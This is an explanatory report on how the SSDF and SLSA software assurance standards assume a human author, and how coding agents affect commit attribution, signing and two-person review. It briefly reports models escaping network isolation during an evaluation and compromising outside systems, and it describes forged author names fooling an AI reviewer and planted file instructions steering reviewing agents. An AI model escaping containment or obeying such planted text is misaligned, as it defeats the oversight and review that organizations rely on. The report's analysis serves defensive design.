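# Human-Authorship Assumptions in Software Assurance Standards, and What Agent-Written Code Does to Them

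## How software assurance standards work and where they assume a human author

Software assurance gives people grounds to trust a program that they did not write and usually cannot inspect. A hospital that buys scheduling software, or an agency that installs a vendor's update, rarely sees the source code and seldom has the staff to read it. Assurance standards therefore set out how an organization should produce software and what records it should keep, so that an outsider can judge the software partly by how it was made.

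Many of the controls in these standards date from a time when people typed nearly all code. A buyer who learned that a developer's colleague had reviewed a change could also assume that somebody had written the change on purpose, understood it, and would be available to explain it if it broke. AI systems now write most of the new code at some large companies, but the records can look the same as before. Whether a buyer can still make those assumptions depends on the control.

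Two standards together cover much of software assurance. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes good practice across a whole organization. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), which came out of an industry effort, deals more narrowly with tampering.

### Risk, control and evidence

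A software assurance standard names a risk, requires a control (an action or technical restriction that should lower the risk), and accepts some form of evidence that the control ran. SLSA, for example, lists the attack on the software company Codecov as one of several that motivated it. The attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious file in the storage area from which Codecov's users downloaded the product. The risk is that someone publishes a file that the official build didn't produce. SLSA's control is to have producers build each release on a platform that records which source and process went into it. Customers use that record as evidence by comparing it with what a correct build should look like. A file made outside the official build has no matching record.

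The Codecov case requires little inference from the record, because a machine wrote it and the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. A code review requires much more. The record is a button click, from which the customer wants to conclude that a competent person read the change and found nothing wrong. Most of the problems with agent-written code arise in that inference.

### The Secure Software Development Framework

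The SSDF is a catalogue of practices that an organization adds to whatever development method it already uses. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft revision, sort the practices into four groups:

- **Prepare the Organization (PO)** covers roles, training, tools and secure working environments.
- **Protect the Software (PS)** covers access to the code, protection against tampering, and the safekeeping of each release.
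- **Produce Well-Secured Software (PW)** covers design, coding, review and testing.
- **Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV)** covers the flaws that remain after release.

Each group contains numbered practices, each practice has one or more tasks, and most tasks come with examples. Practice PW.7, for instance, is to check human-readable code for vulnerabilities. The organization decides which kind of checking to use in task PW.7.1, then does the checking and records the issues in PW.7.2. Examples for PW.7.2 include peer review and static analysis tools, which scan code for known kinds of flaw without running it. The examples are optional. Booth and colleagues describe the framework as a basis for risk-based planning and reject its use as a checklist.

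This focus on outcomes lets a two-person startup and a defense contractor use the same document. The draft also does not define some terms its tables rely on, such as "qualified person", so each organization has to decide what they mean. A company can therefore bring coding agents into its process without contradicting much of the text. A customer who hears that a supplier follows the SSDF learns little about which people did what.

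Software producers use the framework to plan their own work and set terms for their suppliers. Buyers, including US federal agencies, use it as a shared vocabulary in procurement. Under task PO.3.3, organizations configure their tools to generate "artifacts", NIST's term for pieces of evidence. One example given for cases where a tool cannot generate an artifact is assigning someone to create it.

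### Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts

Unlike the SSDF, which is a list of practices, SLSA sorts its requirements into levels. Its specification, now at version 1.2, has two tracks, and each higher level on a track adds protection but takes more effort to implement. The Build track covers how source code becomes a finished package. The Source track, new in version 1.2, covers how the source code itself was produced, and SLSA's *Source* sets out its requirements.

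| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The package has a record of how it was built, possibly unsigned | The code lives in a version control system |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs that record | The history of a branch is permanent, and the platform issues a record for each new state of the code |
| 3 | A hardened platform keeps builds apart and keeps signing keys away from the build steps | The platform continuously enforces the organization's own technical rules |
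| 4 | None defined | Two trusted persons agree to every change on protected branches |

Provenance is a record of where software came from and how it was produced. When a platform signs this record in machine-readable form, it becomes an attestation. SLSA prefers attestations to inferences from a platform's settings because access rules are hard to get right and tend to drift.

SLSA has roughly three kinds of users. A large company can apply it internally, for example to require two-person review of every change that reaches production. An open-source package registry can reject uploads that did not come from a project's official repository. A business that buys software can write a SLSA level into the contract, or ask for certification by an outside auditor. SLSA is also presented as a way to measure progress toward the SSDF.

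A SLSA level concerns whether the package matches the source and whether the source went through the process its owner chose. No SLSA level shows whether features are well designed or whether the developers followed secure coding practices, and none protects against a producer that deliberately ships malicious software.

### From an edit to a release

Both standards attach their controls to a workflow that most software teams share. A team keeps its code in a repository, which stores files and their history. A developer saves a finished set of edits as a commit, which records the changes with an author name, a time and a link to the previous state. In Git, the most common version control system, each commit's identifier is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the commit's content and the commits before it. Nobody can secretly rewrite an old commit, because doing so would change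 its identifier and those of all later commits.

Commits sit on branches, which are named lines of development. A developer usually works on a side branch and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into a branch the team shares. A hosting platform such as GitHub or GitLab displays the added and deleted lines, colleagues comment on them, and automated tests run. An approval is an authorized party's recorded agreement to the pull request.

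Teams normally protect the shared branch by configuring the platform to block any merge until certain conditions hold, such as one approval and all tests passing. After the merge, an automated pipeline builds, packages and signs the software.

All of these controls work on accounts and events. A platform can establish which account approved a change and when, but not whether anyone read the change. The standards have always left that to the people involved.

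### What coding agents do, and how much

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, and commits code with little step-by-step direction. It combines a language model with a "harness", the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. Given a task, the agent reads the relevant parts of the repository, makes an edit, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass or it stops without passing them.

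*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao et al., 2026) studies agents that open their own pull requests against production code. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes two common arrangements. In one, a developer hands work to the agent from an editor and looks over the result before it is ready to merge. In the other, an agent on a remote machine takes a ticket from the team's task list and pushes a finished branch with nobody watching. Agents also review code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. The exact share deserves some caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

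Several companies have published figures for how much of their code AI writes, but the figures measure different things. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of new code at Google in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024. Google says that engineers approve this code but, as the news aggregator Particle News pointed out, does not say whether it is counting lines, accepted suggestions, commits or merged changes. The choice of unit would make a large difference, since one long generated test file can outweigh twenty small repairs by hand in a count of lines.

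Anthropic reports a higher figure. In the amended filing for its share offering, the company said Claude accounted for more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), from the Spanish news agency Europa Press, also gives 90%. Anthropic makes Claude and has strong reason to use it heavily, so its figure is weak evidence of how much code Claude writes at a bank or a hospital supplier.

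Surveys cover more of the industry but rely on developers' own estimates. Respondents to a survey by the code-analysis company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025, a broader category than code that AI wrote outright. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with Google's number and concludes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. According to Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026), a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put AI-generated code at 47% of new code and the share of developers using agents every week at 90%.

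For assurance, the most useful unit to count would be the pull request, because review and approval happen there. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that, across a million open-source repositories, the share of pull requests listing an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the count omits agent-written changes that people submitted without naming the agent.

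The number of changes is growing too. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, and the company reviewed its quality controls as a result, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 718 firms as they adopted AI tools at different dates and found that agents raised coding output, while reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. So the controls that depend on human attention have more to cover, which is a separate issue from who wrote the code.

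### One change to an ordering service

In a hypothetical online shop, the ordering service sometimes slows down because a few customers' programs send thousands of requests a minute. An engineer (the requester) asks a coding agent to add rate limiting, which caps how many requests one customer may make in a given period. Kainan and Hershman use a nearly identical task to illustrate their proposal. The agent edits four files, picks an outside library to count requests, writes the tests and commits the changes. A second agent reviews the pull request and leaves two comments, which the first agent resolves. A person approves the pull request, and the pipeline then builds and signs the release.

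Suppose the change has a flaw. The library keeps a separate count on each server, and the shop runs four servers, so a customer whose requests are spread across them gets four times the intended allowance. The tests pass because they run on a single server.

An auditor who looks at this release later will find genuine records, all in order: a commit with an author name, a review, an approval from an authorized account, passing tests and a valid signature on the package. Yet nobody may ever have asked where the count was kept, and the auditor has no way to tell. A human author could also have overlooked the question, but the auditor could then at least have assumed that one person had thought through the design, and could have asked that person about it.

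### Where the texts assume a person

Kainan and Hershman write that every governance framework and compliance control in software development assumes that a human made the decision. They work for JFrog, which has published a specification for the kind of record they propose. The standards are more mixed than their claim suggests.

The SSDF allows for automation in many places. Task PS.1.1 limits access to code to authorized "personnel, tools, and services". Task PW.2.1 has a design checked by a qualified person who took no part in it, by automated processes, or by both. The framework more clearly assumes people in PO.2.2, which requires training for "all personnel", and in some of the optional examples. One example under PW.5.1 has developers review their own code before anyone else does, though an organization could drop it and still follow the framework.

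SLSA is stricter in its definitions. Its Build track defines source as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons" and treats it as the start of the supply chain, with no provenance traced further back. Under that definition, the rate-limiting change is source only if the approval amounted to a review. The Source track reserves the trusted person role for humans and has a separate trusted robot role for automation. But SLSA also has a guiding principle of trusting code rather than individuals, and it accepts contributors who never reveal their legal names.

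What the texts require and what their readers infer are therefore separate matters, and a control can fail on either count. The term "human-authorship assumption" covers the common element: a fact about a human author that a control relies on without checking it. Four questions, asked of one control at a time, bring such assumptions into the open:

1. What does the control let an outsider conclude?
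2. Which fact about a human author does that conclusion need?
3. Does the fact hold for an agent?
4. If it does not, does anything else supply it?

A fair answer to the third question compares agents with what human authors do in practice, which is often less than the controls assume. People approve changes they have not read, forget why they wrote something, and leave for other jobs.

Some controls pass at the second question because the reasoning behind them doesn't involve an author. Under PS.2.1, for example, a producer can publish a cryptographic hash of each release. A customer who computes the same hash from the downloaded file can conclude that it is the one the producer released.

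At SLSA Build Level 2, forging provenance takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. SLSA relies on deterring people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs, so trust in the provenance depends on potential forgers having something to lose. An agent has no job to lose. Fear of losing their own job should discourage the requester from ordering a forgery, but it does little to stop an agent that gets around a restriction unprompted. Kainan and Hershman recount that in July 2026, OpenAI models in a security evaluation escaped their network isolation and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, behavior that OpenAI called misaligned with the assigned tasks. Build Level 3 offers a better safeguard because it keeps the signing keys out of reach of the build steps, a barrier that does not depend on deterrence.

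Task PW.7.1 defines code review as an activity in which "a person looks directly at the code" and code analysis as the use of tools to find issues, and it lets the organization choose either or both. The second agent in the ordering example is a tool that finds issues, so on a plain reading its work counts as code analysis, and the shop would satisfy the task even if no person had opened the pull request. But a customer who hears that the shop checks every change before release will probably assume that a person reads the code.

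## Accounts, commit signatures and the question of who made a change

An auditor who wants to know why an ordering service keeps a separate request count on each server has to find someone to ask. The records contain a name on the commit, the account that uploaded it and possibly a cryptographic signature. When an engineer works without an agent, these normally identify the person who wrote the code. If an agent wrote the code on the engineer's laptop, they can all still identify the engineer, who may not know why the counts are separate.

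### What Git and the platform record

Git stores two names with every commit. The author is whoever changed the files, and the committer is whoever packaged the changes into a commit. On the Linux kernel project the two can differ, because developers discuss changes by email and only a few contributors may commit them. Git copies both names from settings on the user's machine and accepts any name and email address entered there. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich et al., 2025) therefore treats both fields as unauthenticated. GitHub still uses the author's email address to decide whose profile gets credit for a commit.

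The first identity check comes when someone pushes the commit (uploads it to the shared repository). The platform requires the pusher to log in and confirms that the account has permission. This identifies the account that delivered the commit, whatever the author field contains, but doesn't show whether the account's owner wrote the code. GitHub gives this as its reason for not crediting every commit to the pusher.

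Author, committer and pusher were often different accounts even before agents became common. Holtgrave and colleagues collected 437,211 commits pushed to 7,546 open-source repositories between April and July 2024, and all three roles belonged to one account in only 30.1% of them. Many of the mismatches were harmless. For example, JetBrains has a bot that commits and pushes changes people wrote. The figure covers a few months of open-source work and may not describe companies' private code, but it shows that Git can record the person who wrote the code separately from the machine that delivered it. With coding agents, the roles are often reversed, and a person's account delivers code that a machine wrote. Git can record this too, if someone fills in the author field truthfully.

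### What a signature adds

To sign a commit, a program on the committer's machine hashes the commit's contents, including the names of its contributors, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the commit, including its author name, since it was signed, and that the signer had access to the private key. Nothing in the process checks whether the author name was correct in the first place.

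To tie a key to a person, GitHub lets users upload their public keys to their accounts and displays a "Verified" badge on commits whose signatures match. Holtgrave and colleagues point out that the badge does not prove that the account's owner holds the private key. A stricter optional setting withholds the full badge when the committer and the author are different people, but an agent that commits under an engineer's name with that engineer's key would still get it.

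An agent can sign commits with a developer's key without stealing it, because many developers set Git to sign every commit automatically and an agent on the same machine runs the same Git command. A hardware key that needs a touch for each signature would show that somebody was at the desk, but not that they had read the change.

Most open-source projects could not offer an auditor even this much. Holtgrave and colleagues examined 25.9 million commits from 50,328 projects and found that 15.7% were signed. GitHub had made almost three quarters of those signatures, for commits that users created on its website. The study also found that 95.4% of committers had never signed a commit. Signing has become more common, and about half of the commits from 2023 were signed.

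Signing is still useful. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, define it as binding a verifiable producer identity to a particular piece of software. They argue that customers need signatures because packages pass through mirrors and corporate caches that the original registry does not control. Their subject is finished packages, where customers can use a signature to check which producer released the package and that nobody has tampered with it. They can do this whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

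### How the standards word attribution

The SSDF covers attribution in two of the optional examples under task PS.1.1. In example 2, Booth and colleagues suggest that version control should record every change "with accountability to the individual account". Example 3 reads "Use commit signing for code repositories." An online shop whose agent pushes and signs through the engineer's account has followed the wording of both examples. The draft refers only to accountability to an account, and readers assume that a person is behind it.

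SLSA requires the platform to authenticate "actors" and to document how it identifies them. It strongly recommends that activities on the platform "be attributed to authenticated identities". At Source Level 2, a permanent history allows changes to be attributed "to the actors that made them". The list of source roles does not define "actor", but it includes the trusted robot, so the term evidently isn't limited to people. Yet the same page defines an organization as "a set of people who collectively create Source Revisions", which does not cover an agent that creates them.

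"Who made a change" can mean who composed the code, who decided that it should exist, or who held the credential that delivered it. SLSA counts both creating a new version of the code and moving a branch to point to it as changes. A platform can authenticate whoever moves the branch, but it does not observe the code being written. A person working alone fills all three roles, so the standards had little need for separate terms. In the ordering example, the agent composed the code and the engineer asked for it. The credential could belong to either, and it is all that both standards reliably trace.

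### Labels that named the wrong author

Labels in the commit could fill this gap if they were accurate. Microsoft's code editor VS Code can add a line naming Copilot, the company's AI assistant, as co-author of a commit. In April 2026 Microsoft changed the default for this setting from off to the broadest option, which credits Copilot for any AI involvement, including autocomplete. The news site It's FOSS reports that the change went through a reviewed pull request but that Microsoft did not notify users.

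Developers then found Copilot credited on commits they had made without it, in some cases with AI features turned off. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* (2026). Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* (2026) reports that the developer who merged the change attributed the reversal to a bug in the feature, not to the complaints. One user feared it would look as if they had used an AI tool that an employer had not approved. Counts that rely on co-author lines, such as AI World's figures for open-source pull requests up to May 2026, could also include some of these false credits.

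People can also falsify author labels. In April 2026, Manifold Security showed that an AI code reviewer built on Claude accepted malicious changes because it relied on a forged author name, as SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* (2026) reports. *IronWorm Commits as 'claude.' It Steals Your Anthropic and OpenAI Keys* (2026) describes malware that posed as an agent by putting Claude's name on its commits, which look routine in projects where agents commit often. An author label is a useful lead for an investigator, but it should be backed by a login or another record that the person writing the label could not edit.

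### Three ways to identify an agent

The extent of that support depends on the credential the organization gives the agent. Suppose the flaw in the rate limiter has let one customer overload the shop, and an investigator starts from the commit.

| Arrangement | Who composed the code? | Who asked for it? | Who held the credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the requester's account | Unknown, unless a label or session log survives | Probably the account's owner | The requester, with the agent able to use it |
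| The agent has its own account | Probably the agent | Known if the platform records the requester for each task | The agent's account, or anyone who obtained its key |
| The agent has a short-lived identity tied to requester and task | The agent, in one identified session | The requester named in the credential | That session, until the credential expired |

Using the requester's account takes the least effort, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, calls it a common pattern. The investigator can find the engineer and ask what the task was. But the account's history doesn't distinguish the agent's commits from the engineer's, so if the engineer denies knowing about the outside library, the investigator can't use the logs to check. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny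 an action, and the post warns that agents running with a user's authorization undermine it. Stronger logins help little. Multi-factor authentication for access to development machines, one of the SSDF's examples, shows that a person was present at login, but an agent that starts work ten minutes later inherits the session.

A shared account also makes the damage harder to contain. If the investigator suspects that the agent made the same mistake in the payment service, they would have to rely on engineers' memories to find its other changes. Suspending the account to stop the agent would also lock out the engineer.

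If an agent has its own account, the organization can search its activity and cancel its credential separately. GitHub's cloud-based Copilot agent works roughly this way. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), every commit names Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. This co-author line deserves more trust than the similar label that went wrong in VS Code, because GitHub runs the agent and knows who assigned the task, while the VS Code label relied on a guess about whether AI had played a part.

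A separate account for the agent can still hide who requested a change. If forty engineers send tasks through one company-wide agent account and the platform keeps no record of who sent what, an investigator can learn which machine acted but not who sent the task. With long-lived keys, a commit under the agent's name may also be the work of an intruder. NIST notes in its post that a static key does not prove identity, since anyone who gets hold of it can use it, and that people often leave such keys in configuration files and logs.

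The third arrangement joins the two identities. The engineer logs in and authorizes one task. A server then issues the agent a credential that names both the engineer and the agent, covers only the ordering repository and expires after, say, an hour. Much of the technology already exists. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for granting limited access without handing over a password. Extensions to OAuth tie a credential to a key that only its rightful holder has, so a thief can't use a copied credential. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a paper presented by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, proposes a framework of this kind, in which users delegate restricted powers to agents and keep a clear chain of accountability.

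The investigator can learn from such a credential which agent session pushed the change, on whose behalf and within what limits. The platform has to keep those details after the credential expires. Otherwise, the short lifetime that protects the shop from theft will also erase the record. Delegating work also doesn't mean that the engineer made every decision in it. The engineer's permission to work on the ordering service covered choosing the library, but the engineer never decided to keep the count on each server. A reader similarly commented below the NIST post that every identity can be known and every authorization valid while the work drifts from what the person originally intended.

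### NIST's concept paper on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The project would apply existing identity standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, so that access systems can tell agents from people, link an agent to the user who delegated the work, and log the agent's actions under its own identity. The NCCoE asked for comments on the proposal between February and April 2026.

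The paper raises most of the hard points as questions, including whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how to handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" someone, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorization. One of its three possible use cases is software development and deployment, including agents in automated release pipelines. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover an open-source project that receives pull requests from strangers' agents.

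The project is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk announced for November, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration as still planned. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The page currently uses SI, for Super Intelligence, to mean AI. The center has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, but it has not issued a project description.

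Related work has moved a little faster. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens, the credentials that short-lived identities depend on, and the blog series continued in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* (2026) reports that no standard for agent identity had been ratified by the middle of the year. A company that wants the third arrangement today has to assemble it from existing parts, and neither PS.1.1 nor SLSA's Source track calls for this.

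### Whether an accountable person is enough

Some practitioners would call much of this unnecessary. In their view, attribution exists so that somebody answers for the code, and the requester can do that whether or not an agent typed it. The trade site Enterprise Security Tech quotes a commentator, Surace, as saying, "Every agent should have a human owner." Software organizations already separate responsibility from authorship. For example, SSDF task PO.2.3 includes the example of appointing a single leader who is accountable for releasing software, and nobody expects that leader to have written it. Giving agents their own names also carries a risk, because engineers could then blame the agent for work they should have checked.

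The argument is sound for assigning responsibility. A company can hold its engineers responsible for whatever their agents submit without new technology. That rule would also determine who has to fix the rate limiter.

It does much less for an investigation. Suppose the change had contained a backdoor into the customer database. The engineer might have put it there, hostile text in a file might have misled the agent, or an outsider might have used a stolen credential. If the agent shares the engineer's account, all three can leave the same author name, login and signature. The shop would know whom to hold responsible but not whether to dismiss an employee, change how it runs its agents or replace its keys. An honest engineer would have no way to prove their innocence. Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two industry coalitions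 raised this problem and asked for records that clearly separate human intent from agent execution.

Requiring the accountable person to approve each of the agent's steps would not supply the missing knowledge either. In its August post, NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user clicks "allow" by reflex. The log then fills with approvals that show very little about what the user understood.

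A company can name a responsible person and also give the agent a separate identity, and the post recommends binding the two together. This also answers the worry about blame, because the engineer's name stays attached to everything the agent does. Separate identities take extra work, and a company with two engineers and one agent may reasonably decide to ask around instead. Asking around doesn't work in a company with hundreds of engineers, and its customers have even less chance of reconstructing what happened.

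## Rules that require two people to agree to a change

Even when a company knows which engineer is responsible for a change, it may not want that engineer to make it alone. An engineer with a grudge could put a backdoor in the ordering service, and so could a thief with the engineer's password. Two-person rules guard against both by requiring someone else to agree before a change takes effect. Getting a bad change through then takes a second dishonest engineer, a second stolen account or a reviewer who misses it, so the company doesn't have to know which engineers are dishonest.

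An agent can upload or approve a change just as a person can, but it usually acts on somebody's instructions. If one engineer directs both the agent that writes a change and the agent that approves it, two accounts have agreed but one person controls both. A two-person rule prevents this only if it requires the two accounts to be controlled by different people.

### What SLSA Source Level 4 requires

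SLSA's Source Level 4 spells the rule out in detail. Two or more trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch before it goes in, and SLSA accepts two ways of reaching that number:

- The uploader and the reviewer are two different trusted persons.
- Two different trusted persons review the change.

An upload needs two reviewers when it comes from someone the organization has not authorized, such as a stranger contributing to an open-source project. An early version of SLSA stated this more directly, requiring one approval if the proposer was trusted and two otherwise.

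Version 1.2 defines a trusted person as "a human" whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. An agent therefore can't be either of the two people who must agree to a change, whatever its permissions.

The agreement must cover the final revision. In the ordering example, the first agent edited the code after the second agent commented on it, so an approval given before those edits would not count. An approval applies to only one context, such as a specific branch of a repository, and the platform must clearly show reviewers what they are accepting. SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code.

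The weak point for agent-written code is the uploader. In SLSA's short summary of Level 4, two trusted persons "review" every change, but the detailed requirement allows the upload to count as one of the reviews. That makes sense only under the human-authorship assumption that whoever uploads a change wrote it and knows what it contains. Version 1.2 doesn't include "uploader" in its list of definitions, but an earlier draft described uploading as authenticating to the platform to add or modify content. An agent using an engineer's account does this in the engineer's name.

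### Five ways to handle one change

Suppose that the requester and a colleague are both trusted persons at the online shop and that the agent writes the same rate limiter each time. For the table, suppose also that anyone who approves the change reads it first, that the requester reads it only when approving it, and that the shop makes no exceptions for automation.

| Arrangement | Trusted persons under the rule | People who read the code | Could one person get a bad change through alone? |
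|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the requester's account, and a colleague approves | 2 (passes) | 1 | No |
| The agent uses its own account, and the requester approves | 1 (fails) | 1 | Yes, the requester |
| The agent uses its own account, and the requester and a colleague approve | 2 (passes) | 2 | No |
| The agent uses its own account, and a second agent approves | 0 (fails) | 0 | Yes, anyone who can steer both agents |
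| Two agents use two people's accounts, one to upload and one to approve | 2 according to the accounts (appears to pass) | 0 | Yes, anyone who can steer both agents |

When the agent uses the requester's account, the platform counts a trusted uploader and a trusted reviewer, but only the colleague has read the code. If the agent has its own account instead, and the colleague approves the change while the requester still doesn't look at it, the count drops from two to one. The change then fails, even though the same person has read the same code. The effect is larger when one agent reviews another's code. No person reads the code in either case, but the count is zero when the agents use their own accounts and two when they use people's accounts.

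Separate accounts make agents easier to trace and shut off, but a team that adopts them needs one more human approval per change than a team whose agents work under their requesters' names. A busy team therefore has an incentive not to use separate accounts, which would reduce its review work but make its records worse.

The two-person count still correctly rejects a change that only the requester has approved. Otherwise, the requester could ask the agent for a backdoor and approve it alone, which the rule exists to prevent. The count is too strict when an agent submits work from its own account and a colleague of the requester approves it, since the requester can't get anything through without that colleague. It is too lenient when two agents use two people's accounts, because an engineer could plant an instruction in a file that both agents read and get a change through without either account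 owner's agreement.

SLSA's threat analysis covers this last problem better than its two-person count does. Under its advice on people with several accounts, the producer must ensure that nobody can "control or influence multiple accounts with review privileges", and should keep track of everyone who has both review permission and independent control of a privileged bot. An auditor could reject the two-agent arrangement on that ground, or because no human agreed to the change. But the auditor would first have to learn that agents were using the accounts, which the records don't show because they name only people.

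### Whether a coding agent can be a trusted robot

SLSA has one exception to the two-person rule. An organization may permanently exempt a trusted robot from a policy, for example by letting it merge changes without two-party review. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to outside libraries. If a coding agent qualified, the shop could let it merge the rate limiter without anyone's approval and still claim Level 4.

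The exception for trusted robots doesn't make a robot count as a trusted person. The earlier SLSA draft described a trusted robot as automation that the organization authorizes "to propose and/or approve changes". Version 1.2 replaced those words with "to act in explicitly defined contexts". A second agent's approval therefore doesn't count as approval by a trusted person, and the organization would have to exempt the agent that submits the change.

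To qualify, a robot must have an identity and a codebase that "cannot be unilaterally influenced". Dependabot comes close. An engineer can edit its settings file, but on a protected branch that edit also needs review, and no engineer can make Dependabot write a new discount rule. Other established merge bots work similarly. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) describes bots that merge a change when it meets a rule somebody wrote in advance, for example that the update is minor and the tests pass. These rules don't depend on what the changed lines contain.

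A coding agent writes something new for each request, so one person's prompt can determine what it writes. Other text can also influence the output. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, the Copilot cloud agent combines its task with other contextual information before sending everything to the model. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub limits who can supply this text by accepting tasks only from users with write access to the repository and hiding everyone else's comments from the agent. This keeps strangers out, but a two-person rule should also restrain insiders who have write access.

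Copilot's code reviewer is easier to influence. According to GitHub's documentation, it reads its custom instructions from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. Anyone who can edit the branch, including an agent, can therefore edit the reviewer's instructions. A requester could add an instruction to focus on readability, which might make the reviewer less likely to check where the rate limiter keeps its count.

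Vendors can also change an agent's behavior by updating the model. GitHub chooses the mix of models behind Copilot code review and doesn't let customers switch it, so an update could change how the reviewer judges code without anyone at the shop agreeing. GitHub maintains Dependabot too, but an update to Dependabot has much less room to change what ends up in the shop's code. As an example of a safeguard for trusted robots, SLSA suggests that the robot's own software come from Level 4 source and carry Build Level 3 provenance. A vendor could do this for the harness around a model, but the model gets most of its behavior from training, and two people can't review that behavior as they would source code.

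On a permissive reading, none of this disqualifies an agent. "Codebase" means the program, which no engineer at the organization can alter, and a prompt is only input, like the version number that Dependabot receives. The organization decides which robots to trust and how broadly to define their contexts. On a strict reading, a prompt does for an agent what source code does for an ordinary program, so whoever writes the prompt has the influence that the definition prohibits.

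The permissive reading fits the word "codebase" better, but the strict one fits the purpose of Level 4, which is to stop unilateral changes that subvert the organization's intent. The strict reading also matches SLSA's threat analysis, which calls for producers to require review by two people, "ignoring the robot", even for changes that robots write. The same analysis advises against exceptions in general. In its example, a company waives review for documentation files, and an attacker submits a malicious program named help.md. This advice conflicts with the trusted-robot exception even for Dependabot, and the specification doesn't reconcile the two.

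The strict reading is more persuasive for an agent that accepts free-form tasks, because the permissive one would let an engineer do through the agent what the rule forbids the engineer to do directly. A much narrower agent might qualify, such as one that uses a fixed model and a prompt that two people have approved, and has permission to edit only translations.

Customers may not be able to tell which reading a supplier has adopted. The platform issues a summary that gives the source level, but the summary need not show that some changes were accepted under an exception. SLSA lets each platform choose the format of the more detailed records. The list of levels allowed in the summary also stops at Level 3, apparently because nobody updated it when Level 4 was added.

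### How platforms count approvals

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who assigned Copilot the task does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve the pull request. According to Microsoft's training page *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, this rule ensures an independent review before the merge. The rule also covers pull requests from automated Copilot tasks, which GitHub attributes to whoever set up the automation. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation for four coding agents and call the rule their clearest example of a deliberate accountability boundary.

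In effect, GitHub treats Copilot's pull request as the requester's own, so the requester, like any author, can't approve it. This removes the odd effect of the agent's account, since a colleague's approval counts once whether the agent worked under the requester's name or Copilot's.

GitHub's count still differs from SLSA's. Suppose the shop requires one approval, and a colleague approves Copilot's change. GitHub allows the merge, but only one trusted person counts under SLSA. If the requester also approves, two people count under SLSA, but GitHub still counts one approval because it ignores the requester's. To have GitHub enforce Level 4 for Copilot's work, the shop would have to require two approvals, both from people other than the requester. Copilot's change would then need three people in all, one more than a human author's.

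GitHub can bar the person who assigned an agent's task from approving the resulting pull request only if it has a record of who that person was. Other vendors' agents can open pull requests under their own bot accounts. If GitHub has no record of who gave such an agent its task, that person's approval may count like anyone else's.

GitHub also announced, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 1, 2026), that approvals from Copilot, its AI reviewer, can count toward the number a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Without it, Copilot only leaves comments. Enterprise administrators can block it everywhere or let each organization decide. Organizations can turn it on for all or some of their repositories, or leave the choice to repository administrators. Repository administrators can also limit it to certain file paths. New commits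 cancel Copilot's approval.

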